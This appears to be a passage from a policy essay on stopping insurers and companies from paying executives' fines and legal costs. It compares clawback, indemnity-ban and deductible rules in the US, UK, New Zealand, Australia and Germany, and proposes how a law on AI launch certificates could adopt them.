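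The evidence makes it plausible that executives take less care when they are not personally exposed, but it can't show how much more careful a signer would be without insurance. Canadian companies could also indemnify executives who acted honestly, so even the uninsured executives usually had some protection.

### Clawbacks that companies chose

Before Rule 10D-1, many American companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily. *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior* (2012) found fewer restatements after adoption. In a 2013 study, Ed deHaan, Frank Hodge and Terry Shevlin compared companies that adopted clawbacks with similar ones that didn't. Adopters' financial reporting improved, but their chief executives' total pay also rose.

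Aanen (2018), a student thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, likewise found that pay rose after companies adopted clawbacks, mainly through pay that didn't depend on performance. A student thesis is weak evidence, but the result resembles the switch to salary that Hoffmann and colleagues predict. An executive with more guaranteed pay has less to lose from a clawback that covers only bonuses.

These studies compare matched companies before and after adoption, which removes many obvious differences between them but not the ones researchers don't observe. A board that adopts a clawback may also have just appointed a stricter audit committee or decided to clean up its accounts, and either could explain the improvement.

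Lilian Chan and three colleagues reported in 2015 that companies with voluntary clawbacks manipulated their accounting estimates less but made more business decisions to improve short-term profit, such as cutting research. Total manipulation didn't fall. A clawback tied to restatements penalises executives for false accounts, but not for cutting a useful research project and reporting the saving accurately.

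At an AI developer, the equivalent would be avoiding tests that might produce a bad result. If a certificate says only that the model passed every test the company ran, an executive can make it true by running fewer tests. This would be worse than cutting research to raise reported profits, because the untested risk might be the one the law was meant to prevent.

### What happened when clawbacks became compulsory

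Rule 10D-1 offers a better test because companies no longer chose whether to have a clawback. Michael Dambra, Andrea Pawliczek and Bryce Schonberger studied American companies from 2019 to 2024, comparing those that the rule forced to adopt a clawback with those that already had one (Richter, *Research suggests SEC rule to curb CEO pay improves financial reporting*, 2025).

The newly affected companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published their earnings sooner, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025). Their share prices rose by about 1 to 2 percent around the SEC's main announcements. The study found no increase in chief executives' pay and no move away from performance-based pay, and some companies added performance measures.

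The result on pay surprised Schonberger, whose earlier research had found that boards often restructured pay after another disclosure rule. It also appears to conflict with the studies of voluntary clawbacks. One possible reason is that an executive whose company adopts a clawback voluntarily can threaten to join a competitor without one, which is harder when a rule covers every listed company. Another possible reason is that the expected loss is tiny. An executive with a 1 percent chance each year of losing $193,000, the median recovery reported under the rule, would need only $1,930 a year in extra pay to offset that risk, too little for any study of chief executives' pay to detect.

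This is the most relevant study for a launch certificate law because it concerns a compulsory rule that also bans indemnity. But companies that hadn't adopted a clawback by 2022 probably differed from those that had, and may have had more room to improve anyway. Many companies in the comparison group also had to tighten their existing policies, which could make the measured effect too small.

It is also too early to say whether accounts have become more accurate. Hiring accountants shows effort, but Schonberger noted that restatements often take years to appear. As an example of a recovery, the University of Colorado Boulder cites Macy's, which took back $600,000 in bonuses in 2025 after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery expenses over three years.

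Companies may have spent more on audits because failing to enforce their clawback policy would risk their stock-market listing, and because a public correction would embarrass the board. Most executives had little to lose, so fear of losing pay may not explain the response. If pressure on the company caused the improvement, a launch certificate law could achieve much of it by penalising the company, without making the signer pay anything.

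### Bankers' deferred pay and personal duties

There is much less evidence on deferred pay. Regulators introduced it alongside many other reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, so its effect is hard to separate from those of higher capital requirements and closer supervision.

A laboratory experiment avoids that problem. In a Bank of England working paper from 2018, Qun Harris and colleagues asked volunteers to choose between investments under different bonus schemes. People took less risk when the experimenters capped the bonus or could cancel it after a bad result than when it simply rose with returns. The effect weakened considerably when participants had to reach a performance target to earn the bonus.

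The volunteers played for small sums and saw the results quickly, so the experiment shows little about a banker who waits four years for a bonus. The finding about targets is still relevant to an executive who will receive nothing unless a model launches by June, because the threat of losing money can't discourage a gamble if the executive wouldn't get the money without it. A drafter who relies on malus should therefore look at launch bonuses too.

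In December 2020, the PRA published an evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. About 95 percent of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is encouraging, but the firms were answering their own regulator, and nearly all had an interest in saying that their managers behaved well. The survey also had no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime.

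Carlos Abarca was already subject to the regime when he signed TSB's attestation without properly checking his supplier's assurances. His case shows that personal exposure won't reliably make a signer ask the right questions, but one case can't show that the regime failed, since nobody counts the executives who refused to sign.

### Too much caution, and problems that disappear from view

A legislator might welcome some extra caution, since the harm from a dangerous model falls mostly on outsiders. But caution can also lead a company to release useful models late or never, and that loss is harder to see. Weinberg Center's *More Exciting Scholarship from Professor Mahmud* summarises a study that found mandatory clawbacks were most likely to benefit companies with powerful managers and weak boards. Fast-growing companies with volatile cash flows or heavy research spending were less likely to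 benefit, because clawbacks might discourage risk-taking and innovation.

A leading AI developer may have both a powerful founder and a very large research budget, so the study doesn't give a clear prediction for such a company. The study also measures value to shareholders, which a delayed launch could reduce while making everyone else safer.

Personal exposure can also encourage executives to hide or relabel a problem. When the SEC reopened consultation on its clawback rule in 2021, it worried that companies were choosing opportunistically between "Big R" and "little r" restatements, and the rule eventually covered both. In her dissent, Peirce (2022) replied that the SEC hadn't substantiated this concern. Her point about the evidence was fair, but the concern was reasonable, because if only one label leads to a penalty, people have a reason to choose the other.

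A launch certificate law would create similar choices. A developer could describe a major new model as an update to one it had already certified, or avoid a launch by using a dangerous system only internally. It might also have a junior executive sign the certificate. An executive who fears a penalty may prefer to hear test results in conversation, just as the threat of losing insurance may discourage written records.

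Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves out concealment, because the employee can only take care or skip it, and everyone knows when an accident has happened. If concealment is easy, a larger penalty can lead to more concealment as well as more care. No study described here measures which effect is larger for a safety certificate.

### From faulty accounts to dangerous models

Financial accounts are a fairly good comparison for the parts of a certificate that describe completed work. An executive can find out whether the company ran a required test and whether anyone changed the result, much as a finance chief can check an invoice. Based on the response to Rule 10D-1, I would expect a certificate listing specific tests to lead companies to hire more people for this work and document it better, though this is an inference from one working paper on a different activity.

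Financial accounts are a poor comparison for a statement that a model is safe. More accountants usually make accounts more accurate, because accountants know what a correct figure looks like. More testers may find more dangerous capabilities, but nobody can be sure how many remain. Increasing an executive's exposure can't make up for the lack of a test that would show this.

Bank risk resembles AI risk more closely in that shareholders may not bear the full loss. Taxpayers may bear part of the loss from a bank failure, and victims may bear most of the harm from an AI catastrophe. Hoffmann and colleagues' warning therefore also applies to AI developers, whose boards will look for ways to keep rewarding fast launches if they don't bear the full harm. But banks have failed often enough for regulators to estimate how long the effects of bad decisions take to appear, and no comparable record exists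 for severe AI accidents.

Because such accidents are rare, any future law will also be hard to evaluate. Suppose 20 developers each launch five models a year, and one launch in 1,000 causes a disaster. That is one disaster every ten years on average. If a certificate law halved the risk, a decade with no disaster would still be quite likely with or without it, so counting disasters would be almost no help in judging whether the law worked.

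Researchers would have to measure what signers do before anything goes wrong. They could compare the periods before and after the law takes effect, looking at how often developers delay a launch after a bad test result, how many tests they run and how many problems their employees report. A rise in delays alone could mean either better judgement or fear of signing. The case for better judgement would be stronger if outside testers also found fewer serious flaws in the models executives approved.

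## Laws that already stop others from paying

Several legislatures and regulators already bar companies or insurers from paying an executive's penalties, so drafters of a new rule can copy existing wording. The indemnity ban in Rule 10D-1, the ruling in *Cohen v. Viray* and the British ban on insuring deferred pay protect rules about executive pay. Other restrictions cover the fines, damages and legal costs that a false launch certificate could lead to.

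### The SEC's settlement term

People who settle with the SEC normally sign a written consent. A standard paragraph in it forbids them to seek or accept reimbursement of a civil penalty, directly or indirectly, from any source, including insurance. They also promise not to claim a tax deduction for the penalty.

If an executive settles without findings, others can pay under an ordinary indemnity or a policy like Dole's. But a settlement that includes the SEC's term itself bars others from paying, whether the executive lied or was merely careless.

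An executive who goes to trial and loses may face a narrower ban. In 2013 a jury found Fabrice Tourre, a former Goldman Sachs trader, liable for misleading investors in a mortgage deal. The US District Court (2014) in Manhattan imposed $650,000 in civil penalties. Because the jury's verdict made Goldman a co-violator, the court prohibited him from seeking reimbursement from the bank, but it left him free to seek it from anyone else.

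The SEC's term doesn't stop others from paying legal costs or disgorgement, the return of profits from wrongdoing, so it matters whether a payment is labeled a penalty or disgorgement. The investment bank Bear Stearns paid the SEC $250 million in 2006, of which $160 million was disgorgement. In 2021 New York's highest court held that $140 million of the disgorgement was not a penalty under the bank's insurance, because it represented profits that the bank's customers had made.

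An employer could secretly reimburse the executive by awarding a larger bonus the following year and giving some other reason. That would break the executive's promise, but the SEC would have to discover it. A commentary on Mondaq objected that the SEC was inserting itself into questions of insurance coverage by forcing these terms on defendants. Writing the ban into a statute would largely answer that objection, since the ban would no longer depend on an agency's bargaining power.

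Even a ban that stops everyone else from paying has little effect on a signer as rich as Elon Musk, who paid $20 million in 2018 to settle SEC charges over his tweets about taking Tesla private.

### Penalties on American bankers

The US bank rules go further because they can also leave an executive to pay the lawyers' bills. The FDIC's *Golden Parachute and Indemnification Payments* (2023), known as Part 359, applies to every bank with federally insured deposits and to the companies that own them. It covers cases that a federal banking agency brings against anyone from a director to an ordinary employee, so a bank couldn't avoid it by having a junior manager sign a document.

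The bank cannot legally pay a civil penalty or judgment in such a case. If the case ends in a penalty, a ban from banking or an order to change conduct, whether through a final order or a settlement, the bank cannot pay the person's legal costs either.

The bank can advance legal costs while the case is running, on conditions that reverse those in SpaceX's indemnity template:

- The board must investigate and then state in writing that the person acted in good faith and believed the conduct was in the bank's best interests. At SpaceX, 60 days of silence can establish the right to an indemnity.
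- The board must also find that the payments won't seriously harm the bank.
- The person must promise in writing to repay any money that the rule turns out to forbid, except what insurance has covered.
- The person can answer the board's questions but can't take part in its discussion or decision. If every director is a defendant, an independent lawyer has to review the request.

The rule also defines payment to include forgiving a debt, granting share options and putting money into a trust, so a bank can't get around the ban by replacing a cheque with something of equal value.

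The rule applied to large penalties against two former Wells Fargo executives. Under pressure to meet sales targets, the bank's employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In January 2020 John Stumpf, the former chief executive, agreed to pay $17.5 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, and accepted a lifetime ban from banking. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network, agreed to pay $17 million in 2023 and also accepted a ban.

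Part 359 forbade Wells Fargo to reimburse Stumpf or Tolstedt for their penalties, even though both executives had settled. The bank also cancelled or took back about $69 million of Stumpf's pay and $67 million of Tolstedt's, roughly four times each executive's penalty.

Insurance is the main gap in Part 359. The bank may buy a commercial policy that pays an executive's legal costs, even if the executive loses, and any restitution the executive owes to the bank, but not a penalty or judgment. The law firm Hunton & Williams (2017) points out that the insurance exception is also in the statute that the rule implements, so the FDIC couldn't remove it alone.

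In 2013 the FDIC told banks that they may not buy insurance for these penalties, even if the executive repays the premium. But Part 359 binds banks and their owners, and it doesn't expressly ban a policy that an executive buys independently. It also doesn't apply when the SEC, a state regulator or a shareholder brings the case.

The FHFA, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, generally adopted the FDIC's approach to indemnity in its own rule.

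### British fines and British directors

The FCA's *GEN 6 Insurance against financial difficulties* bars a financial firm from paying an FCA penalty imposed on a current or former employee, director or partner, or on someone who worked for an affiliated company. It also bars any firm from arranging, claiming on or paying out under insurance that would cover such a penalty.

The second ban is unusually effective because UK insurers and brokers are generally regulated firms too, so they cannot honour a policy that an executive has bought personally. Barclays could not have paid Jes Staley's £1.1 million fine, even though he had left the bank, nor could a British insurer.

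The FCA expressly allows insurance for the cost of defending against FCA cases and for any costs a defendant has to pay the FCA. The rules cover only penalties that the FCA imposes. They also bind only regulated firms, so an unregulated parent company, a rich shareholder or an overseas insurer without UK authorisation might still pay. A firm that broke the rules could itself be fined.

The insurance ban dates from 2004. Financial Regulation International's *FSA Rule Changes Bar Insurance Against Regulatory Fines* links the ban's potential impact to the wider penalty powers that Parliament had given the FCA's predecessor. An AI law that created a new regulator could ban insurance against fines at the same time as it gave the regulator the power to impose them.

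Companies outside finance face a different limit under the Companies Act 2006, which voids a British company's promise to pay a director's criminal fine or regulatory penalty. The company also can't indemnify a director for damages owed to the company itself, or for the cost of defending a criminal case that ends in conviction or a lawsuit the company wins against the director. It can lend the director money for a defence, but a director who loses must repay the loan.

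The Companies Act's limits have three large gaps for a launch certificate:

- They protect against promises to directors, so a chief technology officer without a board seat would normally fall outside them.
- The Act lets the company buy insurance for its directors. Whether that insurance can pay a fine depends on other law.
- The limits apply to promises by British companies. An American parent could apparently promise to indemnify a director of its British AI subsidiary.

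The Act also does not make it an offence to pay, and the fact that a promise is void matters only if somebody tries to enforce it. A company that wants to pay may find other ways to reward the director.

### Fines for unsafe workplaces

Workplace safety law is the closest match to a launch certificate. It punishes people for failing to control physical dangers, and in New Zealand and most of Australia, senior officers have a personal duty to check that their company complies.

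New Zealand's *Health and Safety at Work Act 2015* makes an insurance policy ineffective to the extent that it covers a fine under the Act, and no court may grant relief under the policy. It is also an offence to offer, sell or buy such cover, or to give or accept an indemnity for the fine. The ban applies to everyone, so an executive can't avoid it by buying a personal policy or asking a friend to pay.

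The penalties for breaking the ban are fairly low, at up to NZ$50,000 for an individual and NZ$250,000 for a company. An officer who fails in the duty to check can be fined NZ$300,000 if somebody was at risk of death or serious injury. If the company secretly reimbursed that fine and was found out, the officer could owe another NZ$50,000 and still be NZ$250,000 better off, unless a court took the money back. The criminal conviction would probably worry most boards more than the extra fine.

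The New South Wales Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Review) Act 2020* makes it an offence to provide insurance cover for a safety penalty or to take the benefit of that cover, but its two sections on insurance don't make the policy void. At 2019–20 values, the maximum fine was A$50,000 for an individual and A$250,000 for a company. The maximum was half as much for entering into such an arrangement without a reasonable excuse.

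New South Wales also punishes the people who arrange the payment. An officer knowingly involved in a company's offence faced a fine of up to A$125,000 at the same values. A finance chief asked to approve such a payment would therefore have a personal reason to refuse. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons describes the main offence as one of strict liability, which means prosecutors don't have to prove intent.

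The New South Wales ban also applied to existing insurance policies. They could stay in force, but they could no longer cover penalties for incidents after the law took effect. Without this provision, a long-term policy signed before the law could have protected an executive for years.

By January 2025, Victoria, Queensland, Western Australia and the Australian Capital Territory had followed with bans, and South Australia and Tasmania were considering them, according to Berkley Insurance Australia's *Prohibition on insuring WHS fines and penalties* (2025). Marsh's *Work Health and Safety (Amendment) Review Act 2020 (NSW)* notes that Western Australia chose to make the insurance policy void, as New Zealand does.

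These legislatures acted even though courts had long held that nobody can insure against criminal conduct. Insurers sold the policies anyway, though the law firm King & Wood Mallesons called them arguably unenforceable. Regulators were unhappy that directors relied on insurance and indemnity deeds, according to another law firm, Hall & Wilcox. A drafter who relies on courts to refuse such cover on general principles could also find that insurers sell it anyway.

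Legal costs remain insurable in New Zealand, and so do reparations, which are court-ordered payments to victims. Fee Langstone's *What is Statutory Liability insurance and why do I need it?* (2023) describes policies that usually cover both, as far as the law allows. Insuring reparations helps victims get paid, but it can also weaken the ban on insuring fines. Judges can reduce a fine because the offender has paid reparation, so an insurer's payment may lower the fine that the offender has to pay without insurance.

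### Germany's compulsory deductible

Germany restricts insurance for damages, which the bans on covering fines don't address. If a German stock corporation insures a member of its management board, the policy must leave the member to pay at least 10 percent of any loss. The policy can cap the member's share, but the cap must be at least one and a half times the member's fixed annual pay. The rule took effect in August 2009.

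Suppose a board member earns €2 million in fixed pay and carelessly causes the company a €20 million loss. The 10 percent deductible is €2 million. On a €100 million loss, 10 percent would be €10 million, but the policy can limit the member's share to €3 million. Because the limit depends on fixed pay, a member paid mostly in bonuses has a lower limit than one who receives the same total as salary.

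An expert at a hearing in Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, welcomed the aim of making liability influence managers' behaviour again. Tesarczyk objected in written evidence that companies should be free to negotiate their own deductibles, and warned that the rule shifts the risk of a manager's insolvency to the company, because most claims come from the company itself. The second objection is strong, because an insurer can easily pay the €3 million, whereas a manager who has lost a job and a reputation may not be able to.

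The law doesn't stop board members from buying separate policies to cover the deductible, and insurers soon began selling them. The member pays the premium, but as with personal clawback insurance, being careless then costs the member little or nothing extra. Companies can also choose a higher deductible, and lawyers generally don't apply the deductible rule to defence costs.

German law's limits on waiving claims against board members are harder to avoid. A company can waive such claims only after three years and with shareholders' approval, and holders of a tenth of the share capital can block the waiver. In one case, published by the Bavarian legal database Gesetze Bayern (2025), a company had agreed to give up its claims against a board member personally and pursue the insurer instead. The court held that the agreement was void without a shareholder vote, so the company could not claim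 from the insurer either.

### Who paid for the Volkswagen scandal

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The scandal became public in September 2015 and had cost the group about €32.2 billion by the end of 2020, according to *Urteil II ZR 154/23* (2025) of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court. Lawyers for the company's supervisory board concluded that Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, and Rupert Stadler, who had run its Audi subsidiary, had been negligent.

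In June 2021 the company agreed to settle its claims. The D&O Diary (2021) lists the contributions of four executives, including the former managers Wolfgang Hatz and Stefan Knirsch:

| Payer | Agreed contribution | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | About €270 million | 93.8 percent |
| Winterkorn | €11.2 million | 3.9 percent |
| Stadler | €4.1 million | 1.4 percent |
| Hatz | €1.5 million | 0.5 percent |
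| Knirsch | €1 million | 0.3 percent |

Winterkorn's share was less than his pay in a typical year, which was about €15 million from 2012 to 2014. According to the Bundesgerichtshof's judgment, Stadler was to make his whole contribution, and Winterkorn part of his, by giving up claims against the companies, so less cash changed hands than these figures suggest. Volkswagen also promised to protect both men, under certain conditions, against claims by third parties.

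Volkswagen's shareholders approved the deal with more than 99 percent of the vote. Three large shareholders held about 90 percent of the votes, but the smaller ones also voted overwhelmingly in favour. A group of investors sued, and in September 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof annulled the approval of the insurers' settlement because Volkswagen had not properly told shareholders before the vote that the deal freed most other executives from liability (Insurance Journal, 2025). Haufe's *D&O im Dieselskandal* counts about 170 other board members.

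The court sent the settlements with Winterkorn and Stadler back to a lower court in Celle to decide whether the company had adequately answered shareholders' questions about the two men's wealth.

Stadler's contribution had meanwhile lost most of its value, because he had offered to give up severance pay that the company no longer owed him. The severance depended on every criminal case against him ending without a conviction, and his fraud conviction became final in December 2025. Reuters' *Volkswagen schnürt Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler nochmal auf* (2026) reported that Volkswagen had opened talks with him on a new settlement.

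Volkswagen put the other agreements to a second shareholder vote in June 2026. It told shareholders that the insurers would now pay €277.7 million, and this time the agenda spelled out the waiver for other board members (Volkswagen, 2026). AWP's *SdK klagt erneut gegen VW-Diesel-Vergleich mit Winterkorn* reported that both agreements won more than 97 percent of the vote and that the investor group SdK sued again.

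In October the Celle court annulled the approval of Stadler's settlement, according to dpa-AFX's *VW-Aktie im Minus* (2026). Volkswagen had justified his small contribution by saying he could not pay more, but the court found that shareholders had too little information about his wealth to judge this. The ruling is not final, and the court has yet to decide on Winterkorn.

More than eleven years after the scandal broke, how much the executives should pay is still in dispute. The deductible didn't prevent a settlement in which insurers paid nearly everything. The rule on waivers has had more effect, because it let a small group of shareholders challenge the settlement. Their challenges succeeded because information was missing, but the courts haven't ruled that the executives must pay more.

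### California's limits on insurers

California has no general ban on paying an executive's fine, but two sections of its Insurance Code could affect signers at Anthropic and OpenAI. One of them, Section 533, is the "wilful act" rule that the insurer RSUI tried to use in the Dole case. It expressly preserves cover for negligence.

Courts read section 533 into every policy that California law governs, and the parties can't contract out of it. An insurer could therefore try to prove after a settlement that the signer had lied, even if the policy required a final court finding of fraud. The insurer would have to show more than recklessness, so a signer who never opened the test results would probably still be covered. The section doesn't generally stop an insurer from paying for the signer's defence.

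Section 533.5 is stricter but applies to fewer cases. It forbids insurance for fines, penalties or restitution in criminal cases, and in lawsuits that the state's attorney general or a local prosecutor brings under unfair competition and false advertising laws. Unusually, it also bars insurers from paying for the defence in those cases.

Under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, a signer who lied would have fallen within section 533.5, because the lie would have been perjury, which is a crime. The August version had no perjury wording, and a civil penalty under a separate AI statute would not automatically fall within the section. A state prosecutor might still bring the case within it by suing under the unfair competition law, which treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

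In 2013 a California appeal court held that section 533.5 did not prevent an insurer from paying to defend Richard Lopez, a transplant surgeon whom federal prosecutors had accused of conspiracy and false statements. The court found that the ban on defence cover applied only to cases brought by state and local authorities. A signer facing federal charges over a false certificate could rely on that ruling.

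Both sections restrict only insurers, so the company can still pay the signer under an indemnity, and California's Labor Code may require it to. A company can also try to avoid the sections by arguing that another state's law governs the policy, as Dole did successfully in Delaware.

### Have the bans made anyone more careful?

The argument for these bans rests mainly on deterrence theory, as King & Wood Mallesons acknowledge in their account of the Australian reform. That theory is hard to test because legislatures rarely change only one thing at a time. New Zealand's 2015 Act carried over an insurance ban from the previous safety law, so comparing accidents before and after 2015 would not measure the ban's effect. New South Wales introduced its ban in the same Act that made grossly negligent safety offences easier to prosecute.

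The study of Rule 10D-1 has a similar limitation, since companies became subject to the clawback and the indemnity ban at the same time. Researchers could run a better test in Australia by comparing safety spending and accidents in New South Wales with those in South Australia and Tasmania, which still had no ban nearly five years later. They would have to account for the pandemic, which began just before the New South Wales law took effect.

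A New Zealand business adviser quoted in NZBusiness' *Is insurance being used to paper off cracks in workplace compliance?* described a flood of inquiries from worried owners who wanted more insurance because they didn't understand the 2015 Act. One adviser's experience can't show how common this mistake was, but it fits the law's design, which still lets people insure against legal costs and reparations.

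### How much of the bill each restriction leaves

A ban on paying a signer's fines for them may cover only a small part of what the signer owes. In the worked example, the fine was $5 million of the officer's $55 million in bills. If the law stopped everyone else from paying the fine but let them pay the rest, the officer's expected cost would be $500,000, against a gain of $50 million.

| Restriction | Fines | Damages | Legal costs | Cover the executive buys personally |
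|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC settlement term | Nobody else may pay the civil penalty | No restriction | Others may pay | May not pay the penalty |
| US bank rule, Part 359 | Bank and its insurance may not pay | Bank may not pay a banking agency's judgment; its insurance may cover restitution to the bank | Bank may advance them, but the executive must repay uninsured costs after a penalty or ban; insurance may pay | No express ban |
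| FCA rules | Regulated firms and insurers may not pay | No restriction | Others may pay | Regulated insurers may not pay the fine |
| UK Companies Act | Company may not indemnify directors | Company may not indemnify directors for what they owe it | Company may pay, unless the director is convicted or loses to the company | No restriction |
| New Zealand safety law | Nobody may insure or indemnify | Insurers may pay reparations | Others may pay | May not cover the fine |
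| New South Wales safety law | Nobody may insure or indemnify | No restriction | Others may pay | May not cover the fine |
| German deductible | No restriction | Company's policy must leave the board member at least 10 percent, up to a limit | Generally outside the deductible | May cover the deductible |
| California Insurance Code | Insurers may not pay in criminal cases or public suits over unfair competition or false advertising | Insurers may not pay for wilful harm | Insurers may not pay in state criminal cases or those public suits | Same limits as company cover |

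## Choosing and drafting the restrictions

A law on launch certificates should bar anyone from reimbursing a signer's fine, take back recent pay when a certificate proves false, and hold back the signer's share awards until the model has a record in use. It should leave in place the insurance that compensates victims and let the company keep paying legal bills as they arrive.

The hypothetical chief technology officer who certified unfinished tests for a $50 million gain initially faced an expected cost of zero, because the case settled without findings and other people paid every bill. The changes raise that cost to $9.5 million, which is less than a fifth of the gain. Restrictions on reimbursement and pay therefore aren't enough on their own, and the law also needs better detection and some penalties that money can't cover.

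### What the AI bills leave open

Two AI bills contain clauses against shifting liability that a drafter could easily mistake for limits on executive indemnities. SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it, would have voided contract terms that waived liability under the bill, made it harder to enforce, or shifted it to others in exchange for their use of the developer's products. The clause was aimed at developers that make their customers bear the liability. An indemnity moves the cost from an executive to the company in exchange for the executive's work, so the clause would not have covered it. A plaintiff could argue that an indemnity "burdens" enforcement, but the state would still collect its money, and probably more easily.

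The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* as a model bill for state legislatures. It would make developers of frontier models liable, without proof of fault, for catastrophes such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. It would void any contract that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify a frontier developer. The company that built the model is itself a frontier developer, so its promise to indemnify its own executives would stay valid.

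That promise could become more valuable under the model bill, which defines a developer to include anyone who controls the company through "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. A chief executive who decides on releases might therefore owe damages jointly with the company, plus civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation. The company could pay all of it.

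Read literally, however, the clause could void the developer's liability insurance, because an insurer is a person other than a frontier developer. That would leave victims with less money to collect. The bill's stated concern is contracts that pass liability to business customers, so a court might read the clause more narrowly, but anyone who copies it should expressly exempt insurance.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026) has no clause on indemnity or insurance. If an individual owed the Act's civil penalty for breaking an emergency order, ordinary corporate law would determine who could pay it.

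### A ban on reimbursing fines

It is easiest to bar others from paying the signer's fines, because no victim depends on that money. If the signer must pay alone, the state may collect less, but the people the model harmed are no worse off.

The ban should bind the signer as well as the payer, because a state that may have no practical way to punish an overseas insurer can still punish the executive who takes the insurer's money. The SEC's settlement term and New Zealand's safety law both work this way. However, New Zealand's maximum fine for accepting reimbursement is too low to copy, at a sixth of the safety fine an officer could face.

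On that scale, an executive who secretly accepts a $5 million reimbursement, and has to return it if caught, can expect to gain money unless the chance of being caught is above about 86 percent. If the extra penalty were twice the reimbursement, the executive could expect to lose money at any chance above one in three.

In the hypothetical case, the officer now pays the $5 million fine. At a 10 percent chance of enforcement, the officer's expected cost rises from zero to $500,000.

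That is tiny, but a larger fine would now have an effect. A fine of $50 million would add $5 million, provided the officer could pay it. A large fine that nobody may reimburse is frightening for honest people, so it should apply only to signers who lied or failed to take reasonable care.

### Why victims' insurance should stay

A rule for settlements could be modeled on Germany's 10 percent deductible. The officer would then pay $4 million of the $40 million settlement in the example, an expected cost of $0.4 million. The advantage over a fixed fine is that the officer pays more when the harm is greater.

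Restricting insurance for damages would make victims' compensation depend partly on the signer. An officer who has to contribute $4 million has a reason to hold out for a smaller settlement, even when the company and its insurer are ready to pay, and an officer who has lost a job may not have $4 million. Raising the fine by $4 million would cost the signer just as much without delaying anyone's compensation. The legislature could set the fine as a percentage of the harm and direct the money to a fund for victims. The better choice is therefore to leave insurance for damages unrestricted.

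The conduct exclusion in these policies does need replacing. Under an exclusion like the one in Dole's policy, a final finding of fraud ends the cover, so the people harmed by a signer's lie can collect only what the signer owns. A statute could instead require the insurer to pay the victims up to the policy's limit and then recover the money from the signer. The signer would owe the same amount, but the insurer would bear the risk that the signer can't pay. Insurers would charge more for this, and some might refuse to offer it, so a legislature should consult them before enacting it.

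### Legal costs

In the example, the signing officer's legal costs are $10 million. A ban on paying these for the officer would add $1 million to the expected cost, twice as much as the ban on reimbursing the fine. But an innocent officer would face the same $10 million bill, and one who can't afford a defence may have to accept a penalty for something they didn't do.

The company should therefore remain free to advance legal costs, but some signers should have to repay them. It is hard to decide which ones. Under the US bank rule, Part 359, anyone who ends up with a penalty must repay uninsured costs, even after a settlement. Suppose a regulator offers to settle with an honest officer for $200,000 after the company has spent $10 million on lawyers. Under a rule like Part 359, accepting would cost the officer $10.2 million, so the officer would have to keep fighting.

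A narrower, fairer duty would require the signer to repay only if the decision or settlement records that the signer knew the certificate was false. A signer who certifies "I have read the test results" without having read them would meet that condition. The company could deduct the debt from any share awards it still holds, which gives it better security than the unsecured promise in SpaceX's indemnity template.

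A dishonest signer will prefer a settlement that doesn't record what they did and knew. The statute can prevent this by requiring the regulator to publish those facts with every settlement. Some signers would then go to trial, and the regulator would win fewer cases quickly. But a regulator can publish findings and still reach a settlement. Carlos Abarca's settlement over the TSB launch came with detailed findings, and he still received a discount.

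The calculation adds nothing for legal costs, because even under this rule the officer may reach a settlement that doesn't record knowledge. The expected cost stays at $0.5 million.

### A clawback that needs no restatement

Section 304 and Rule 10D-1 recover pay only after a company restates its accounts, so a launch certificate law needs a different trigger. The Failed Bank Executives Clawback Act, a bill that 14 senators from both parties reintroduced in March 2026, would require the FDIC to recover all or part of senior executives' pay after a large bank fails, without requiring a restatement. The bill covers banks with at least $10 billion of assets and reaches back three years before the failure (Jones, 2026, *Mapping Bank Exec Clawback Risk Ahead Of Revived Bill*).

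Someone has to establish that a certificate was false, because this is less obvious than a bank failure. The regulator should make that finding after hearing the signer, who could appeal to a court. The finding should not depend on a court judgment against the signer in another case, because most cases settle before judgment.

The certificate should separate facts from opinions. An investigator can check facts, such as whether the developer completed a test and whether the signer read the result. If a factual statement is false, the signer should lose the pay unless they can show they took reasonable care. Whether the model is safe enough is an opinion, and the signer should lose pay over it only if they did not honestly hold it or had no reasonable grounds for it.

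In the invented case, the officer knew the tests were unfinished and so would have to return the $30 million of recent incentive pay. At 10 percent, that adds $3 million, for a total of $3.5 million. This assumes the regulator makes the finding in every case it enforces. If it made the finding in only half of them, the clawback would add $1.5 million.

An executive could correctly object that much of the $30 million had nothing to do with the launch, but nobody could reliably work out which part did. Section 304 already takes a full year's bonuses because that is simpler. The objection is stronger when the executive was merely careless, so the regulator should then be able to reduce the amount.

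The law should make the company try to recover the signer's pay and let the regulator take over if the company hasn't started within six months. Because both could act, neither a friendly board nor an overstretched regulator alone could let the signer keep the pay.

### Holding awards until the model has a record

The officer also has $60 million of unvested share awards. If they vest evenly over four years and the lie emerges after 18 months, the company has $37.5 million left to cancel, which would add $3.75 million to the expected cost. If the company had instead held all the awards that were unvested at signing, it could cancel the full $60 million. That would add $6 million, bringing the total expected cost to $9.5 million.

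The length of the hold is a guess, but two years of general use is a reasonable start. It would give users, attackers and outside testers time to find many flaws, and it avoids the very long deferral that Hoffmann and colleagues' model predicts would backfire. Two years is weak evidence of safety if few people use the AI model, so the release of the shares should also depend on outside checks. The FRONTIER Act would provide such checks for the largest developers by requiring a licensed verification organisation to report on their safeguards at least every six months.

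If each launch restarts the delay, a developer that releases several models a year could withhold the same shares indefinitely. The law should therefore cap the delay, for instance at two years after each award's original vesting date.

More seriously, a hold gives the signer a reason to keep quiet about a flaw until the shares arrive. The clawback reduces this temptation if it also covers shares released from the hold, but doesn't remove it, because recovering shares that an executive has already sold is much harder than cancelling shares before their release.

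### Rewarding companies that take pay back

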